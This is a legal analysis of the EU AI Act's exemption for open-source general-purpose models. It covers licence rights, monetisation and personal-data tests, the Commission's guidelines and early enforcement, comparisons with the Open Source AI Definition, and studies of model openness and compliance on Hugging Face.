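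Meta and Mistral both publish model weights, but in July 2025 Mistral signed the finished code of practice and Meta refused. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral signed even though it had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to key parts of the Act. Both companies were responding to the rules for general-purpose models as a whole, so their decisions are weak evidence of how they value the exemption.

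### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers of exempt open models remain subject to these powers, but they have fewer duties for the Commission to enforce.

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. A provider of an exempt model needs to do neither, but should be ready to show that it qualifies for the exemption.

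The Commission's first requests to model developers included questions about the duties that providers of open models keep. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It chose developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it had contacted them, so it is unclear whether any of the requests concerned an open model. Many well-known open models were on the market before August 2025, and their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

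Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider. If the model is exempt, they cannot object to the lack of Article 53(1)(b) documentation, but they can report a missing copyright policy or training summary.

The Commission's strongest power is less effective against open models. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could end access across the EU to a model that runs on a company's own servers. It could also make the provider of an open model remove the official download, but copies would remain on other people's computers.

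*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to check what providers declare about their models, including how much compute they used. For an open model, such a check could also determine whether the exemption applies, because the provider makes the first estimate of whether its model has passed 10^25 operations.

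## What a model must offer to count as free and open-source

Both exemptions require a free and open-source licence, but the Act does not define the term. Under recital 102, users must be able to "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the work. Article 53(2) omits the word "freely" and also requires the provider to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage.

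Kazeeva finds another contradiction in the recital. Lawmakers first wrote that open models ensure high transparency if their providers publish this material. They then added that a licence is free and open-source "also when" it lets users run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the work, provided they credit the original provider and keep the same or comparable terms of distribution. Kazeeva reads the two sentences as alternatives, so that either publication or a suitable licence would be enough, whereas Article 53(2) requires both. The Article prevails over the recital. "Also when" may simply mean that a licence can still count as open if it requires credit or makes users share their versions on the same terms.

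The European Commission set out its interpretation for general-purpose models in its July 2025 guidelines. The licence must be open, the provider must not monetise the model, and the weights and certain information must be public. Courts need not follow this interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

### The four rights in the licence

The licence must grant four rights, and a provider whose licence lacks any of them loses the exemption.

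| Right | What the licence must allow | Conditions the provider may set |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone interested can obtain the model without paying | Reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification |
| Use | Anyone can use the model without restriction or charge | Credit to the provider; the same or comparable terms for redistribution; some safety terms |
| Modification | Anyone can alter the model without paying | None listed |
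| Distribution | Anyone can pass on the model or an altered version | Credit and copyright notices; the same or comparable terms |

The Commission gives four examples of clauses that disqualify a licence: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on redistribution, extra licensing above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for specific uses.

The Commission's position on safety clauses is less clear. In paragraph 80 of the guidelines, it says the licence must allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those on credit and redistribution. In paragraph 84, it accepts safety terms that reasonably restrict use in areas with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. The two paragraphs are compatible only if paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80, and probably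 a narrow one, since the licence must still generally permit use for any purpose.

A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would almost certainly pass. A ban on using its output to train competing models would fail, because it protects the provider's business rather than the public. A ban on all medical use is harder to judge. Medicine carries serious risks, but the ban would also stop a doctor from using the model to summarise journal articles, so an authority might find it disproportionate.

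Providers may verify users before a download, but the checks must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence that excluded everyone in the EU would not qualify as free and open-source. A system in which the provider approves or refuses each request at its own discretion would probably not qualify either, because "anyone interested" could no longer count on obtaining the model.

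### Payment and personal data

Article 53(2) does not mention payment, but Recital 103 denies the exemptions to components that providers supply "against a price or otherwise monetised". Kazeeva objects that open-source developers have never understood "free and open-source" this way. The Free Software Foundation uses "free" to mean freedom, not price, and the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, lets people sell open-source software. Lawmakers gave no reason in the recital for treating AI differently.

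The recital's examples of monetisation include technical support and other services related to the component. Read literally, they would disqualify a company that gives its model away and sells optional support, which is a common way to earn money from open-source software. The European Commission avoids this result by asking whether users have to pay. It counts these arrangements as monetisation:

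- free academic use combined with paid commercial use, or with payment above a certain scale;
- compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance;
- paid services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
- hosting only on the provider's own platform, if users must pay for access or see paid advertisements.

Charging for optional services does not disqualify a model as free and open-source, even if those services include premium versions with advanced features. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which are firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

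If users must provide personal data to get or use the model, the Commission treats this like monetisation, unless the provider processes the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially. The recital also allows processing to improve compatibility or interoperability.

This limits how providers can verify users. A provider may ask for a name and email address to prevent abuse, but would lose the exemption if it used the addresses for marketing. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) notes that users had to complete a consent form to get the weights of Meta's Llama 2. The Commission does not explain what happens if a repository, rather than the provider, requires users to register.

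### Whether the payment test covers AI systems

The model guidelines do not cover AI systems, so a developer who sells an open-source spam filter must work out whether recital 103 also limits Article 2(12). The recital refers to "AI components", meaning the software, data, models, tools, services and processes of an AI system, rather than to whole systems.

Two arguments support applying it to systems anyway. First, the 2023 Parliament text that Kazeeva quotes exempted "AI components", where Article 2(12) now exempts systems, so lawmakers may have kept the old term in the recital while still intending it to limit the general exemption. Second, it would be odd if a developer lost an exemption by selling one part of a system but kept it by selling the whole.

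On the other side, Article 2(12) mentions only the licence. The Act treats components separately elsewhere, for example in recital 89. Recital 103 would still have a purpose if it did not apply to Article 2(12), because it limits the exemptions for models and for suppliers of components. The passage on open-source systems in the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines cites recital 102 for the meaning of an open licence and does not mention payment (European Commission, 2026).

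The narrower reading fits the text better, but until a court decides, a developer who charges for a system should not rely on the exemption. The choice of reading makes little practical difference, because a system outside the three exceptions has few duties even if the exemption does not apply.

### Weights and information

Kazeeva points out that the Act does not settle whether the information that providers must publish includes source code. The European Commission does not mention code either, but it requires instructions and tools for building the model into a system.

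Which code a provider must publish probably depends on the model. If common software can already run the model's architecture, the provider may not need to publish any. If the architecture is new, others cannot use the weights without code to run them or a description precise enough to write that code from. Training code is less essential, because people can fine-tune a model with their own code.

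### Five kinds of release

Suppose that five companies each publish the weights of a general-purpose model without systemic risk, together with the required information.

| Release | Licence test | Payment test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 licence, free download | Passes | Passes | Exempt |
| Research-only licence | Fails | Fails too if the company sells commercial licences | Not exempt |
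| Licence with a user-number threshold | Fails | Fails too if larger users must pay | Not exempt |
| Licence with behavioural restrictions | Depends on the restrictions | Passes | Uncertain |
| Apache 2.0 licence, free download and a paid API | Passes | Passes if the API is optional | Exempt |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the work for. Its main conditions concern credit and copyright notices, and the Commission accepts conditions of this kind.

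Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 included a user-number threshold, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. The Commission's test does not depend on how many licensees a restriction affects, so Llama 2 fails it even though hardly any company is that large. Any later model with such a clause also fails.

Behavioural restrictions are difficult to judge, and BloomZ is an example. According to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, its weights are covered by a Responsible AI Licence that requires users to disclose clearly that generated text comes from a machine. The Llama 2 licence only forbade users to present the model's output as written by a human, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider a much weaker requirement. The weaker rule is easier to defend under the Commission's test because it targets deception, whereas a duty to label all generated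 text also covers harmless uses, such as writing a shopping list. BloomZ could therefore fail the licence test even though it was among the most transparent models in their survey.

A paid API, through which customers use the model on the company's servers, does not disqualify a model as long as people can also download the weights and run them elsewhere. Few people own the hardware needed to run the largest models, and Kazeeva worries that only a few rich companies can exercise the freedoms that open licences grant. But users can rent servers from other companies, so the provider's API is probably still optional in the Commission's sense.

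### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, after the Act entered into force. As Kazeeva explains, the definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. Developers must also provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data, so that people can modify it.

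| | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required |
| Information on training data | Not a condition, though a public summary is a separate duty | Required, in enough detail to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Safety restrictions on use | Allowed if proportionate | Not allowed |
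| Selling the model | Ends the exemption | Allowed |

Neither standard is stricter on every point. A company can qualify under the Act by publishing only its weights and information on architecture and usage, all under Apache 2.0, while the definition also requires code and data information. But the definition, unlike the Act, allows the company to charge for the model.

Even the Open Source Initiative's definition does not require developers to release their training data. They must describe all of it, including data they cannot share, and list where others can obtain the public and commercially available parts. A hospital could use a detailed description to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients' records. Some critics objected that a system without open data is not open source, because the data is part of its source. Others proposed separate labels for systems with and without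 open data. The Initiative answered that copyright and privacy law often prevent developers from sharing data, and that a stricter rule would keep open-source AI out of fields such as healthcare.

### The dispute over a stricter test

Kazeeva fears that the Act's low requirements will encourage "openish" models, give users a false sense of security and weaken the Open Source AI Definition. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, working from a February 2024 draft of the Act, gave a similar warning about open-washing, in which companies take credit for openness while withholding critical information about training. They compare it to fair trade coffee, arguing that large companies adopted that label and diluted its standards. If an open licence were enough to qualify, a provider could apply one to the weights, which reveal very little, and still get the legal benefits.

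The Act requires more than a licence, but the additional information need not cover training, so the concern largely remains. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are less convincing when they call the training summary a vaguer substitute for documentation, because providers of closed models must publish the summary too.

A strict test, by contrast, might exclude nearly all providers. The provider of a less capable model would then take on at most the three duties that the exemption lifts, which would burden a small laboratory but would be unlikely to stop a large company from publishing a model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argued before the Commission issued its guidelines that most open-weight models, including those of Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. It predicted that their providers would face the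 full duties for systemic risk, which might discourage them from releasing models. This overstates the effect of a strict test, because systemic risk does not depend on the licence.

De Gregorio also warned that a loose test could let capable and risky models escape scrutiny. The exemption excludes models with systemic risk, which largely addresses this danger, provided the Commission identifies those models correctly.

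A stricter test that made information on training data a condition of the exemption would give more information to the AI Office and to companies that build on open-weight models. It would not necessarily tell the public more, because non-exempt providers do not have to publish the documentation they must supply. Lawmakers chose to make the training summary a separate duty, so such a test would probably require an amendment to the Act rather than Commission guidelines.

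Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would prefer to measure openness by degrees and across many features. But an exemption either applies or does not, so lawmakers would have to choose a minimum score. They warn that companies would lobby to give the most weight to the features that are easiest to provide.

### Studies of openness and compliance

In a 2024 survey, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers described them as open. They scored each on 14 features, giving 1 point for open, 0.5 for partly open and 0 for closed. Among the text generators, OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat came close to full openness. The makers of roughly the bottom third released little besides the weights, and models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low.

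The survey is good evidence that companies used the word "open" loosely in early 2024, but a model with a low score may still pass the Act's test. Only about five of the 14 features for text generators are relevant to the exemption: the base weights, the fine-tuned weights, the licence, the description of the architecture and the model card. A model with full marks on these and none on the other nine would score 5 out of 14 and could still qualify.

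In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index, which continues this work with 15 features. By 27 August 2026 it listed more than 120 models and model families, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. In December 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld judged that the new Mistral 3 models did not set a new standard for openness. The index is a useful place to start checking a model because it collects evidence on availability, documentation and access. But anyone assessing eligibility must still read the licence closely and check the payment terms and the training compute.

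*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined what developers wrote about the Act in the public Hugging Face repositories that existed on 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards, which describe models, datasets and applications, only 1,394 (about 0.03%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two. Nine claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. One owner treated the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 operations as if it were part of the Act.

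Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some publishers may not mention the Act because they rely on the open-source exemption. Their data cannot confirm this, because they counted only explicit mentions in English, and many publishers may be unaware of the Act or have no duties under it. They also describe the exemption as requiring information on training, but Article 53(2) does not require it.

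Their figures on missing documentation are more relevant to eligibility. About a third of the three million model repositories had no model card, so users may have had nowhere to find the required information on usage. They also cite an earlier study by Stalnaker and colleagues, which found that only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Some of the others may state their licence elsewhere, but a model with no licence fails the Act's test even if anyone can download it, because nobody has permission to modify or redistribute it. Many of these repositories probably hold small or lightly modified models whose publishers do not need the exemption.
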